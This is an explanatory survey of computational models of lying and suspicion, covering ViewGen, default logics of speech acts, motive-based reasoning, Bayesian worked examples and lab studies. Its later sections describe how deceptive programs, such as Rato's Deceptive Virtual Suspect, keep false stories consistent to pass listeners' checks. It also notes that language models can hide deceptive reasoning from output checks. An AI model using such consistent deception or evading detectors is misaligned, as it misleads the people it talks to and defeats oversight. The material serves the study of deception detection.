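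A listener can look at how efficient the answer is. ViewGen first finds a plan in which the reply achieves an obvious goal, such as answering "no". It then looks for a shorter plan that achieves the same goal without the reply. Here the speaker could have just said "no", so if the speaker is rational, they must have had a reason for choosing the longer plan.

A speaker may answer indirectly because they have a second goal. Someone who asks whether they can swim today and hears "The waves are too strong and you'll drown" gets both an answer and a warning. The other possible reason is that the speaker wants to avoid something the direct answer would have led to. To ascribe this goal of avoidance, ViewGen has to find an outcome that could follow from the direct answer without further action by the speaker. For example, once the cook has said "no", other people can blame the cook for the cakes.

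This is one of the few methods so far that might catch a speaker misleading with a true statement. If the buyer asks whether the engine is sound, "It passed its inspection in March" is a less direct answer than "yes", and the buyer could ask why the dealer chose it. The reason might be innocent, since an inspection is also evidence that the engine is sound, and choosing between the explanations requires some view of the dealer's motives. The method is worse at catching lies, because a dealer that is willing to lie can just say "yes", which is as efficient as an answer can be.

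### Perrault's rules for withdrawing an inference

ViewGen's treatment of speech acts draws partly on the work of Raymond Perrault, who had written the INFORM and CONVINCE operators with Cohen. In *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse* (1987), Perrault proposed using default rules to express what an utterance conveys. A sentence normally conveys that the speaker has a certain belief, but a particular speaker may not have it, for example when being ironic or insincere. He developed this proposal in a 1990 chapter, *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory*.

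A default rule in this logic lets an agent draw a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else the agent believes. In ordinary logic, adding a premise can never remove a conclusion. Here it can. Appelt and Konolige (1988), in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, set out the theory, which comes down to a few rules:

| Rule | Type |
|---|---|
| Someone who utters P believes P | Default |
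| If A believes that B believes P, then A believes P | Default |
| An agent that observes an act believes that it happened | Strict |
| Agents remember what they believed and go on believing it | Strict |

Agents can also apply the default rules when they reason about each other's beliefs.

When the dealer says that the engine is sound, the buyer concludes by the first default that the dealer believes it, and by the second comes to believe it too. A buyer who doesn't detect a lie ends up with the same beliefs as if the dealer had told the truth. The dealer now thinks that the buyer believes the engine is sound, so the second default would make the dealer believe it as well. But the dealer's existing belief that the engine is cracked persists and blocks the default. This prevents liars from coming to believe their own lies, which could happen with Cohen and Perrault's operators.

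If the buyer already thinks the dealer knows about the crack, this belief persists too, so the buyer can't conclude that the dealer is sincere. As in ViewGen, the listener makes the usual inference unless it contradicts something the listener already believes about the speaker.

The theory does worse with a speaker who has no opinion. Suppose the dealer has never looked at the engine and says it is sound because that is what buyers like to hear. By default, the dealer thinks the buyer now believes the engine is sound. By the second default, the dealer comes to believe this too, since it has no contrary belief. Appelt and Konolige object that, under the theory, a speaker could convince itself of anything it had no evidence about just by saying it. Frankfurt called this kind of speaker a bullshitter, but the theory makes the dealer sincere.

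This problem has no easy fix, because a rule that ignorance persists would stop the dealer from convincing itself but would also stop the buyer from learning anything. Wilks and colleagues also find Perrault's treatment of ignorance counter-intuitive, and they criticise theories of this type for ignoring differences between individuals, such as expertise. In ViewGen, the dealer would at least have to consider the buyer trustworthy about the engine before adopting the buyer's opinion.

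Another problem is that, under the strict rule about memory, a listener that believes the engine is cracked can never change its mind, whatever anyone tells it. If beliefs don't always persist, the theory doesn't determine whether the listener keeps its old belief or adopts the new one.

Appelt and Konolige solve these problems by ranking evidence. Their lowest level contains the strongest evidence, such as knowledge that the speaker is lying. The defaults about speech acts go one level up, where anything on the lowest level can override them. A listener accepts P unless the lowest level contains evidence of one of these things:

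- the listener has good reason not to believe P
- the speaker doesn't believe P
- the speaker doesn't intend the listener to believe P, because, for example, the speaker is only testing a microphone

A speaker can't acquire a belief by asserting it. If a dealer who never looked at an engine tells a buyer that it is sound, the buyer comes to believe it, but the dealer still doesn't know. How easily a listener changes its mind depends on where its existing beliefs rank. A firm belief goes on the lowest level and overrides the utterance, while a weak one goes above the speech-act defaults and is overridden. Appelt and Konolige implemented the theory in GENESYS, a system that plans utterances, but they leave it to others to decide how firmly a listener should hold its beliefs.

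The listeners in these logics reason better than real people, who contradict themselves and miss obvious consequences of their beliefs. In *Intentions in Communication*, a review of the volume containing Perrault's chapter, Ramsay (1991) objects that the usual logical treatment of belief makes agents perfectly consistent and has them believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Perrault's listener never misses a contradiction, but it still believes the dealer because it has no reason to suspect a lie.

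### Why the test rarely catches a liar

Lee and Wilks acknowledge that little of this would work on real deception. To recognise a lie, ViewGen must already believe that the speaker disbelieves what they are about to say, and in most situations a listener has no such belief. They compare the task to keyhole recognition, in which an observer has to work out an agent's plan without the agent's help. Unlike an ironic speaker, a liar doesn't want the listener to work out what they are doing and doesn't provide the information needed to do so.

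This is why they use their definition of deception mainly to rule deception out. They also leave open whether defining an indirect remark by what it is not is enough. Their evidence for the approach consists of worked examples. They were also investigating its use in medical counselling, where they say conflict and deception are common.

They also conceded that the definition was too strict for all but the simplest cases, because it covers only one speech act at a time. A speaker can say something earlier in the conversation that makes the main lie look sincere. For example, the dealer might first mention that a mechanic checks every van on the first of the month. The buyer has no reason to doubt this, so it accepts the claim and assumes that the dealer believes it too. When the dealer later says that the engine is sound, the remark fits what the buyer already thinks the dealer believes.

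Lee and Wilks's other example is a speaker who takes control of the conversation and steers it away from the subject. If the dealer keeps the buyer talking about the van's doors until the buyer has paid, it never mentions the engine, so ViewGen has no remark to test.

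## How can a listener weigh a speaker's possible motives?

ViewGen can identify a lie only if it already represents the speaker as disbelieving the statement. Listeners rarely know what a speaker believes, but they often know what the speaker wants. Someone viewing a flat can't tell whether the seller believes it is quiet, but does know that the seller wants to sell. Several models of suspicion start from what the listener knows about the speaker's goals.

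### What a suspicious listener asks

Some early work was about doctors and patients. *Deception and Suspicion in Medical Interactions* (Castelfranchi, de Rosis and Grasso, 1999) cites work on doctors who give placebos and on teenagers with diabetes who lie in consultations. It also describes XANTHIPPE, a program that simulated dialogues in which agents with different personalities try to resolve a conflict. The program behaved believably in most of the simpler situations, but it couldn't handle evasion, reticence, omission or stronger forms of deception. To handle reticence, a program has to consider why a patient who never mentions drinking might want to avoid the subject.

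In 2000 members of the same group followed this with a paper on the sources of uncertainty in modelling suspicion. A suspicious listener can be uncertain about at least these questions:

- Does the speaker know whether the message is true?
- Would the speaker gain if I believed it?
- Is this the kind of speaker that would lie for that gain?

A false message is probably not a lie if the speaker doesn't know it is false, has little to gain from it, or is unwilling to deceive. A seller who has visited the flat only in the daytime may be honestly wrong about the noise at night. A tenant who is moving out anyway gains little by calling the flat quiet. Some sellers will admit to the noise even if they lose the sale.

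In *Trusting the messenger and the message*, Villata, Paglieri and colleagues divide trust in a source into competence (whether the speaker knows) and sincerity (whether it would lie). In their framework, the quality of the information also affects how much the listener trusts the source afterwards. Da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata include motives directly in *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability*, where whether a listener accepts a message depends partly on what the listener believes about the source's goals.

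A listener can judge a speaker's honesty and knowledge separately, though a single trust score, which Sarkadi and colleagues use, would be simpler. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue against a single score because trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, and requires a theory of the other agent's mind. Separate judgments are also practical because dishonesty and ignorance call for different responses. A penalty for lying might make a dishonest seller more careful, but it won't help an honest seller who has never spent a night in the flat.

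### Working out what the speaker would gain

Bridewell and Isaac (2011), in *Recognizing Deception*, describe how a listener could discover a motive during a conversation. In their example, a patient in an emergency department complains of a terrible headache and says that he is allergic to Tylenol and that Vicodin really helped last time. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and Vicodin combines the same drug with a narcotic, so anyone allergic to Tylenol should be allergic to Vicodin too.

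A naive physician believes everything her patient says, decides to prescribe Vicodin, and then realises that he must be allergic to it. She can offer ibuprofen instead, to be safe. But she has no model of the patient, so she can't consider why he said what he did.

A physician may be sceptical of a patient, perhaps because a nurse has warned her that he is an addict. When he says he has a headache, she concludes only that he wants her to believe it, written bel(L, goal(S, bel(L, P))). She then works out what she would do if she believed everything he wants her to believe, and finds that she would prescribe Vicodin.

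This simulation helps her find a motive by showing what the patient would gain from being believed. Mary could have used it on John's story about Robert Redford.

Most people are neither as trusting as the first physician nor as wary as the second, so Bridewell and Isaac also describe a third, who trusts the patient at first and becomes sceptical later. Her attitude changes when she finds a contradiction in his claims and can think of an ulterior motive. To look for a motive, she asks whether an unrelated goal could explain his request for Vicodin, which intoxicates as well as relieves pain. She therefore stops treating his claims as facts and stores them as things he wants her to believe. She still wants to treat him, because that goal came from her job rather than from his claims, but she may now recommend a rehabilitation clinic.

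The patient's possible motive helps the physician tell a lie from a mistake. In another version of the conversation, the patient says he is allergic to Advil but that Motrin helped. Both are brands of ibuprofen, so he has contradicted himself in the same way. But neither drug is a narcotic, so the physician can't see what he would gain by lying and may conclude that he has mixed up the names. ViewGen had no way to choose between a lie and a mistake when it didn't know what the speaker believed.

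Bridewell and Isaac say that the listener still needs the contradiction, because a listener that acted on a possible ulterior motive alone would seem paranoid or accusatory. A patient who knew what was in Vicodin could say that Tylenol does nothing for him. The physician would then have the same motive to consider but no contradiction to make her act on it.

Sometimes a listener detects a contradiction but can't identify the speaker's motive. Bridewell and Isaac give an example involving Münchausen by proxy, in which a caretaker invents or causes a child's symptoms. A mother insists that her daughter has chronic sinus problems and asks for an X-ray, although an examination finds nothing wrong. The physician trusts the examination and stops treating the mother's claims as facts, but can't identify a goal that would explain them. The physician might first infer that the mother wants unnecessary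 tests, then diagnose Münchausen by proxy, and only then conclude that she has been deceiving people.

In *Reasoning About Deceit*, a later summary, Bridewell and Isaac suggest that a listener that can't infer an ulterior motive should be able to resolve a disagreement by asking for clarification or correcting the speaker. This is sensible for the patient with the Motrin, but with this mother it could leave the physician explaining the test results to someone who already knows her daughter is well. The framework was only a design in 2011, so the physicians are worked examples rather than a test of a program.

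### When a goal outranks the truth

Anyone selling a flat has a motive to call it quiet, whether or not it is, so a listener has to judge whether the seller would call it quiet even if it were noisy. To represent this, Isaac and Bridewell's 2014 model includes a default goal for every speaker of saying only what it believes. An ulterior motive is any goal that the speaker ranks above this one. A speaker with an ulterior motive may still be telling the truth, since a patient who would willingly lie to get Vicodin can also have a terrible headache.

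The model is for a listener that believes P and hears the speaker say ¬P. The listener can classify the remark by combining what it thinks the speaker believes with whether it thinks the speaker has an ulterior motive:

| What the speaker believes | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| P | A lie | A slip of the tongue |
| Neither P nor ¬P | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| ¬P | Misleading with a true statement | An honest mistake |

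The bottom row makes sense only if the speaker's words and what they imply can differ in truth, as they do in Pratt's true remark about flattery.

Evidence about a speaker's motive can help a listener work out the speaker's beliefs, and evidence about the beliefs can narrow down the motive. If Jones knows that Pratt wants to cause trouble at work, he only needs to find out what Pratt believes about the promotion. If Pratt has been away for a month and can't know the reason for the promotion, Jones can focus on whether Pratt is fishing for information or bullshitting. The setting can also rule out some possibilities, since bullshit is common by the water cooler but unlikely on a witness stand.

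Isaac and Bridewell add that a listener should infer only as much as it needs to decide what to do. An emergency doctor may need to know only whether a patient asking for pills is lying. A general practitioner may also need to know why, because an addicted patient should get treatment, while one who plans to sell the pills can be sent away.

The model can recognise one kind of ulterior motive, pandering, by its structure. A speaker who panders says whatever it thinks the listener wants the speaker to believe. Isaac and Bridewell's example is a politician who tells a fundraising rally in Detroit that Michigan has beautiful trees. The politician is pandering if he says this because the audience wants to hear it, even if he and the audience all think the trees are beautiful.

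Isaac and Bridewell combine these ideas into a six-step procedure but leave the rules of inference for later. The difficult step is asking whether the speaker has an ulterior motive, because the buyer can easily see that the seller wants to sell but can't see how the seller ranks that goal against T. Isaac and Bridewell also assume that the listener already disagrees with the speaker, so the table doesn't include a buyer with no opinion about the noise.

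### Judging speakers by their record

A speaker's past behavior is one source of evidence about whether it would lie. In *Modelling Suspicion as a Game Mechanism for Designing a Computer-Played Investigation Character*, Alvarez and Peinado propose a game in which the player is a murderer trying to get somebody else arrested, and the computer plays a detective based on television's Lieutenant Columbo.

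The detective labels every claim true, false or unknown. It initially accepts a suspect's claim if it has no record of that suspect lying. If the suspect has lied about a related topic, it labels the new claim false, and if the lie was about something else, unknown. When two suspects contradict each other, it supposes that the disputed claim is true, then that it is false, and rejects whichever supposition conflicts with something it knows for certain.

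In the example, a writer has been murdered by a colleague. The writer's wife says he had no enemies. The colleague says the writer was working on a book about the Mafia, and a list of Mafia members turns up on the writer's desk. The list seems to support the colleague's story until the detective notices that it has been folded, as if someone had carried it in a pocket. The writer would have had no reason to fold a list to leave on his own desk, so somebody else probably put it there. The detective stops trusting the colleague and doubts everything else he has said.

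The rules don't take into account who would gain from a claim, which is odd for a murder mystery. A suspect who would benefit if the detective believed the victim had enemies gets the same initial trust as one who wouldn't. The record also can't expose a suspect's first lie, which may be the only one the murderer needs. A listener that labels a known liar's next claim false, rather than unknown, risks the automatic disbelief that harmed Sarkadi's sceptical listener. Alvarez and Peinado had not yet built the reasoning program, so they could not test how often the detective would catch the player.

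### How far should a motive lower belief?

A listener doesn't have to decide whether the seller is honest before learning something from what it says. Suppose the buyer thinks that the flat is equally likely to be quiet or noisy, and that the seller knows which. The buyer also thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller's motive is strong enough to make it say "quiet" regardless. Otherwise the seller will tell the truth. When the seller says the flat is quiet, the probabilities change like this:

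| Seller | Flat | Before the message | After "It's quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would say "quiet" regardless | Quiet | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |
| Would say "quiet" regardless | Noisy | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |
| Truthful | Quiet | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 |
| Truthful | Noisy | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0 |

The message rules out the last case, because a truthful seller would have admitted to the noise. The other cases had a total probability of 0.80, so the buyer divides each of their probabilities by 0.80 to make them add up to 1.

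The buyer's belief that the flat is quiet rises only from 0.5 to 0.625. The probability that the seller has an overriding motive rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and the probability that the seller has just lied is 0.375. The buyer can reasonably become both more suspicious of the seller and slightly more confident that the flat is quiet, because half of the sellers who would say "quiet" regardless own quiet flats.

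If the chance of an overriding motive had been only 0.1, the same words would have raised the belief to about 0.91. In general, if q is the buyer's initial belief that the flat is quiet and m is the probability of an overriding motive:

P(quiet | "It's quiet") = q / (q + (1 − q) × m)

This is higher than q whenever m is less than 1 and the buyer started out uncertain. If m is 1, the message does not change the buyer's belief. A motive can therefore make a message less informative, but in this model it never makes the message evidence for the opposite.

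The buyer's initial belief matters as much as the seller's motive. If the flat is above a nightclub, the buyer might start with only a 20% chance that it is quiet. With m at 0.6 again, the seller's assurance raises this to 0.29. The probability of a lie is 0.71, so the buyer should now think the seller is probably lying, even though its motive is the same as before. Repeating the assurance wouldn't help the seller in either case, because every kind of seller that said "quiet" once would say it again.

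The figure of 0.6 is the probability that the seller would let the gain from being believed override the truth, or in Isaac and Bridewell's terms, rank that gain above T. This differs from the probability that the seller would gain from being believed, which is close to 1 for anyone selling a flat. A buyer that confused the two would learn nothing from any seller. To estimate the figure properly, the buyer needs to know something about how often sellers in this position lie, which the model doesn't include.

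### Can an incentive give a lie away?

People can identify lies almost perfectly from incentives under the right conditions. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) asked 32 students to describe either their favourite or their least favourite high school course. Each student first had to watch a clock for 15 minutes. A fellow student then explained that they could say they liked or disliked the course, but that one answer would mean another 15 minutes with the clock, while the other would let them leave straight afterwards with full credit. The answer that let them leave was a lie for 16 of the students and the truth for the other 16. All 32 gave that answer.

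In three experiments, a total of 244 other students watched recordings and judged whether each description was a lie:

| What the judges saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| The instructions, then the description with sound | 99% |
| The instructions only | 97% |
| The description only, with sound | 58% |
| The description only, without sound | 51% |
| The instructions, then the description without sound | 76% |

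The silent recordings were useless on their own, and judges who knew the incentives were much less accurate when they also saw the recordings. Bond and colleagues think people trust body language so much that they let it override better evidence. They recommend paying more attention to a suspect's incentives and less to behavior.

The 97% result depends on an incentive that worked on every student. Judges could get nearly every answer right by assuming students would avoid the clock, and Bond and colleagues acknowledge that such complete compliance is probably uncommon in real life. Judges could also learn the truth from the instructions. A judge who heard that a student could leave early by claiming to dislike her favourite course already knew that she liked it, just as a buyer in that position would know that the flat was noisy before the seller spoke.

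Bond and colleagues give a harder case, in which a man on trial for murder denies that he did it. He has a strong motive to deny it whether he is guilty or innocent, so a juror can't tell which he is by considering what he stands to gain.

The main objection to detecting deception from motives is that honest speakers often have the same motives as liars. A motive shows that a lie would benefit the speaker, but not that the speaker has lied. In the example of the flat, the seller is telling the truth with probability 0.625, so a buyer that treated the motive as proof of a lie would be wrong more often than right, and would be unfair to every honest seller. Honesty would also be pointless, because a seller with a quiet flat couldn't persuade the buyer by saying so.

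Despite this objection, a listener can use a speaker's possible motives to decide how much to rely on a message and which claims to check. The buyer has little reason to check the seller's remark that the previous owner was a dentist, but should probably visit the flat at night or talk to a neighbour.

### Adding an independent report

In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) studied how well people combine the possibility of deception with other evidence. They asked 180 people in the UK to investigate whether a suspect was a hitman for the mob, starting with a 10% chance that he was. Two inspectors would report on him. An honest inspector had a 5% chance of being wrong, but there was a 10% chance that both inspectors were working for the mob, in which case they would know the truth and always state the opposite.

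Suppose both inspectors report that the suspect isn't the hitman. Honest inspectors would probably say this, because he probably isn't. Corrupt inspectors would say it only if he was the hitman. The probability that they are corrupt should therefore fall from 10% to about 1%. If both report that he is the hitman, the probability should rise to about 52%, because honest inspectors would be unlikely to say this, while corrupt ones would say it if he was innocent, which he probably is.

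Participants handled this badly. When the inspectors cleared the suspect, only about one in ten participants said that deception had become less likely, and the average estimate of its probability went up. In another version, the inspectors contradicted each other. This should have ruled out corruption, since corrupt inspectors would both have told the same lie, but participants still put its probability at about 25% on average.

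Pilditch and colleagues attribute many of these errors to participants neglecting the initial probabilities. Another possible reason is that participants expected corrupt inspectors to protect the suspect every time, whatever the instructions said. A report that cleared him would then be a reason for suspicion, just as "It's quiet" is from a seller who would always say so. A listener needs to know both how likely the speaker is to be a deceiver and what a deceiver would say in each situation.

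Participants were better at judging whether deception had become more likely, less likely or neither once a forensic expert and an eyewitness had also reported. In the groups where the inspectors had agreed, between 3% and 30% of participants answered correctly after hearing only the inspectors, and between 56% and 77% did after each independent report. Their numerical estimates often remained too high or too low, but most of them understood that agreement from an independent source should make the inspectors less suspect and that disagreement should make them more so.

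The buyer can use a neighbour in the same way. Suppose the neighbour has no interest in the sale and is right about the noise nine times out of ten:

| | After the seller says "quiet" | If the neighbour agrees | If the neighbour says "noisy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flat is quiet | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| The seller has an overriding motive | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| The seller lied | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

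The buyer learns much more about the seller from the neighbour's report than from the seller's motive. But these numbers apply only if the neighbour is independent. If the seller chose the neighbour, or will pay the neighbour a share of the price, the second report may be no more informative than the first.

### When a weak argument backfires

A speaker's motive can make a true statement count against them if the listener expected stronger evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, demonstrated this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see all five sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", and the other wins if the judge says "shorter".

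A contestant who wants the verdict "longer" would normally show the longest stick available. If that stick is only six inches, the other four are probably short enough to bring the average below five, even though a six-inch stick is slightly longer than the midpoint and so looks like weak evidence for "longer".

The 723 participants first predicted which stick a contestant would show from an example set, then acted as judges. About two-thirds expected the contestant to choose the strongest evidence. After these participants saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had backfired. The other participants averaged 50.1.

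Barnett and colleagues explain this with a model of a listener who reasons about how the speaker chose the evidence. In the model, a number β represents how strongly the speaker wants to persuade. When β is zero, the listener expects the speaker to choose a stick at random and takes the evidence at face value. As β rises, the listener expects longer sticks from the contestant arguing for "longer", so more of the possible sticks are shorter than expected. This model fitted the judgements better than models in which listeners compare evidence with a fixed standard. However, the experiment didn't control what participants expected of the contestants, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also had to think about the contestants' choices before judging any evidence, which may have made them more alert than usual.

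The same reasoning applies to the flat. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller wants to sell but won't say anything false. If the flat is quiet all week, 90% of such sellers would say so and 10% would say only that it is quiet on Sundays. If it is noisy on weekdays, 80% would fall back on the remark about Sundays. The buyer starts at 0.5 and hears that the flat is quiet on Sundays:

P(quiet all week | "quiet on Sundays") = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

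The seller has said something true in the flat's favour, and the buyer is now fairly sure that the flat is noisy on weekdays. Such reasoning gives a listener some protection against a speaker that misleads with true statements, a kind of deception most earlier models could not detect.

However, Barnett and colleagues note that if the listener isn't sure about a speaker's agenda, the speaker may avoid its strongest argument to seem neutral, and some of their participants may have expected this. The contestants also had to show a real stick, whereas a seller that is willing to lie can say that the flat is quiet all week, not only on Sundays.

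## Would coherence and plausibility checks catch a consistent deceiver?

A consistent deceiver is one whose messages fit one another and everything the other agent can check, so by definition it passes both coherence and plausibility checks. For example, a seller could say that a noisy flat is quiet all week and make sure that everything else it says agrees with that claim and with what the buyer can check. A plausibility check won't expose the lie, because a quiet flat isn't unusual. A coherence check won't either, because the seller never contradicts itself. The practical questions are how easily a deceiver can become consistent and whether it can still get what it wants.

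The argument that these checks fail goes like this:

1. The checks use only the speaker's messages and what the listener already believes.
2. A deceiver can model both.
3. It can therefore try out each message in advance and discard any that would fail.
4. So deceivers pass about as often as honest speakers do, and passing says little about honesty.

### What is a pass worth?

Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on the pass rates. Suppose a listener thinks that 20% of speakers are deceivers. Let h be the share of honest speakers that pass the check, and d the share of deceivers that pass. When a speaker passes:

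P(deceiver | pass) = 0.2d / (0.2d + 0.8h)

| Honest speakers that pass | Deceivers that pass | Chance of a deceiver after a pass | Chance of a deceiver after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 99% | 21.6% | 2.4% |

In the first row, the deceivers are clumsy and the check works well. In the second, they pass as often as honest speakers, so the check doesn't help the listener tell them apart.

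The third row allows for honest speakers who sometimes report surprising truths. An honest dealer may have to say that a ten-year-old van has done only 9,000 miles, while a dishonest one can pick whatever mileage buyers expect. Passing the checks then raises the probability that a speaker is dishonest from 20% to 21.6%, which is too small a rise to act on. But a listener that treated every failure as a lie would be wrong about 98% of the time, because nearly everyone who fails is honest.

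The check could be the same in every row. A developer who tested it on clumsy deceivers would get the first row's results and might expect them to hold against careful ones. The check could still help catch honest mistakes, since people who are mistaken don't choose their errors to be believable.

### Speakers designed to pass

Early deceptive programs screened their messages against the listener's checks. De Rosis and colleagues designed Mouth of Truth to plan around the listener's criteria for believing, and Christian's planner rejected any lie that the listener could expose before its ulterior goals were met. In both programs, the listener's test constrains the speaker's search, so a stricter test narrows that search if the speaker knows about it.

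Rato, Ravenet and colleagues (AAMAS, 2017) extended this to a whole false past in *Strategically Misleading the User*. Their Deceptive Virtual Suspect, a character in an interrogation game, adjusts its account of what it did to fit what it believes the player knows.

The suspect stores its past as a set of events, each with details such as a time, a place and the people involved. The game's author marks how compromising each event is. The real story never changes, but the suspect also keeps a parallel story for each person who questions it, and a record of what that person knows. Suppose it was with the murderer just before the murder, and the player asks who it was with. The program then works roughly like this:

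1. It finds the true answer and sees how compromising that answer is.
2. It decides whether to tell the truth, hide the information or lie.
3. To lie, it can make an altered copy of the event, change the event's details, or replace a person or place everywhere in the story.
4. It ranks possible replacements by how compromising they are, how well they fit the context, and whether the player already knows about them.
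5. It puts the new version in the parallel story and takes later answers from there.

Rato and colleagues note that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, partly because a liar has to keep track of the lies alongside the real events. People can slip when they do this, but a program can keep both in a database, and replacing a name everywhere prevents one kind of slip.

They report only a preliminary experiment, in which the suspect behaved differently depending on how players questioned it, and they don't say how often players caught it lying. The suspect is therefore evidence that a program can automate this sort of consistency, but not that people would believe the result.

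### Evidence the deceiver doesn't know about

The suspect's story fits its record of what the player knows, but that record may be incomplete because the program builds it from the questions and answers in the conversation. If the player has watched a security video and hasn't mentioned it, the suspect may tell a lie that the video disproves. If the player instead asks, "Why were you with him at nine?", the suspect learns it has to explain the meeting. A listener with private evidence therefore does better to ask an open question first and reveal the evidence later.

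Mouth of Truth had a cruder model of its listener. *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013) points out that it acts as if the listener had the same beliefs and reasoning rules as itself. Such a speaker can't foresee an objection based on something it has never heard of. Dias and colleagues built characters for the party game Werewolf that keep track of who saw what, so a character can tell that one player heard a whisper and another didn't. These characters still assume that everyone reasons by the same rules.

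Piotr Gmytrasiewicz at the University of Illinois Chicago is training AI systems to use private evidence when they receive messages. According to UIC Engineering's *Modeling deception*, the systems weigh a message against their own observations, as well as physical actions, earlier messages and what they know about the speaker's sincerity.

Private evidence may also protect listeners who don't have any. Suppose one buyer in four has stood outside the flat at midnight without telling the seller. If the seller can't tell which buyers have done this, it runs a 25% risk of exposure each time it says the flat is quiet. A seller with a reputation to lose might decide to be honest with everybody. A more careful deceiver would lie about something no buyer could have observed, such as its reason for moving.

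### More questions and more witnesses

A false story also has to survive further questions. Suppose an honest speaker gets through each question without an apparent contradiction 99% of the time, and a liar 95% of the time. After 20 questions, 82% of honest speakers and 36% of liars would have passed all of them. If 20% of all speakers are liars, a speaker who passes every question has only about a 10% chance of being a liar.

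This works because the liars slip more often than honest speakers, and each question gives them another chance. A program that answers from a stored story may slip no more often than an honest speaker. If it also answers each question without a slip 99% of the time, the chance that the speaker is a liar stays at 20% however many questions the listener asks.

Researchers now use similar checks on language models. *AI Deception* (2025) describes methods that have one model cross-examine another, and others that test whether a model gives different answers to logically equivalent questions. It also notes that checks on final outputs miss cases where a model uses deceptive reasoning to reach an answer that looks correct.

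Questions are more useful if somebody else can check the answers. If the deceiver claims to have spent the evening in a bar, each detail it adds gives the barman another chance to contradict it. The deceiver can check its story against the barman's memory only if it knows what he remembers. It can also claim to have forgotten, which is safer but makes the story less convincing. A deceiver with an ulterior goal needs its story to last only until it gets what it wants, so the listener has to ask the barman before then.

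Witnesses who seem to support one another can still mislead a listener. In Rose's puzzle about the king and the painted dots, the second man's answer appears to confirm the first man's, although neither knew the colour of his own dot.

Listeners can also compare what the same speaker told each of them. Since Rato's suspect keeps a separate false story for each person, two detectives who question it separately might hear different accounts. Each account would fit what the suspect thought that detective knew, but the accounts might contradict each other.

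### Can a lie be both believable and useful?

The argument against the checks also works only if a message that passes them can still do what the deceiver wants, which isn't always true. As in the rain example, a message the listener already thinks is 90% likely can raise a belief of 0.30 to at most 0.33. A deceiver that sends only one very plausible message therefore can't change the listener's mind much.

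The deceiver can get around this limit by sending several messages, each of which would pass a plausibility check on its own. Suppose the listener thinks ten details are independent and each 90% likely. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the listener accepts them all, a belief of 0.30 could rise to as much as 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86.

A listener could instead check the whole story, and would find that its prior probability was only 35%. But a true story with ten details can be just as unlikely, so a listener that rejected long stories for this reason would reject many honest ones.

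Deceivers can avoid the problem entirely through concealment, because they can preserve a false belief with remarks that the listener finds completely ordinary. The van's buyer, for example, already believed that the engine was sound, so the dealer had no belief to change.

### Is reasoning harder to hide than wording?

Li and Santos (2012) argue in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process* that a deceiver's reasoning can reveal the deception even when its wording doesn't. In their account, honest speakers reason from evidence to a conclusion, while deceivers start with the conclusion they want and adjust their other claims to support it. Li and Santos expect hiding this distortion to take much more mental effort than hiding suspicious wording through careful phrasing, because the deceiver has to consider what the listener thinks it is trying to do.

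Their method compares a speaker's claims with what that speaker would normally believe, and with what honest people who reach the same conclusion believe. Someone who has changed their mind should stand out in the first comparison but not in the second.

Li and Santos tested the idea on one simulated deceiver, a celebrity in a Hong Kong television drama who falsely accuses a fan of rape. A belief network of 16 propositions represents what she really believes. To produce her false story, they added the conclusion that he raped her as if it were evidence, then recalculated her other beliefs. A second network, representing a real victim, has the same conditional probabilities and differs in only two starting beliefs. They also slightly altered the two networks to create 29 honest agents to compare her with.

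The deceiver's false story misreported nine of her beliefs. The method predicted each of her claims from those of similar agents and measured how unusual the prediction error was. Eight of the nine misreported beliefs stood out by more than three standard deviations, and none of the beliefs she reported truthfully did.

The comparison with honest people who reached the same conclusion revealed much less, as no claim was more than 1.6 standard deviations from theirs. The claim furthest from theirs was that the fan was new to the club. She didn't deny this, even though she accused him of giving her drugs at a party and a newcomer there would have had trouble getting any.

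Li and Santos also wanted to tell lies from honest errors, so they compared her story with versions of it that contained random errors:

| | Her false story | Stories with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between how unusual a claim was for her and how unusual it was for honest people with the same conclusion | −0.52 | 0.31 to 0.98 |
| Unusual claims that her conclusion and the evidence would predict | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 in a typical story |

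The negative correlation means that the claims she changed most tended to be the most convincing. Random errors made claims unusual by both standards.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the simulation creates a lie by assuming the conclusion first, which is the pattern the method is designed to find. It includes only one deceiver and no one who has honestly changed their mind. The strongest signal requires a record of the deceiver's earlier statements, and Li and Santos assume that none of those were deceptive. A listener has no such record for a stranger, and a deceiver who has told the same false story from the beginning would be consistent with its earlier statements.

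When the two researchers published a later version of the model, Santos told The Dartmouth, Dartmouth College's student newspaper, that getting a computer to extract the arguments from a story was still an open challenge. Santos also said the biggest data problem was collecting enough from people who deceive. Brendan Nyhan, who studies misinformation, warned in the same article that deceivers work out what a detector checks for and change their approach.

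A program could adapt in this way quite easily. PRACMA ran a second copy of itself to predict the buyer, and a deceiver could run a model of an honest speaker in the same way and copy its claims. For a program, the extra mental effort that Li and Santos rely on is only extra computation.

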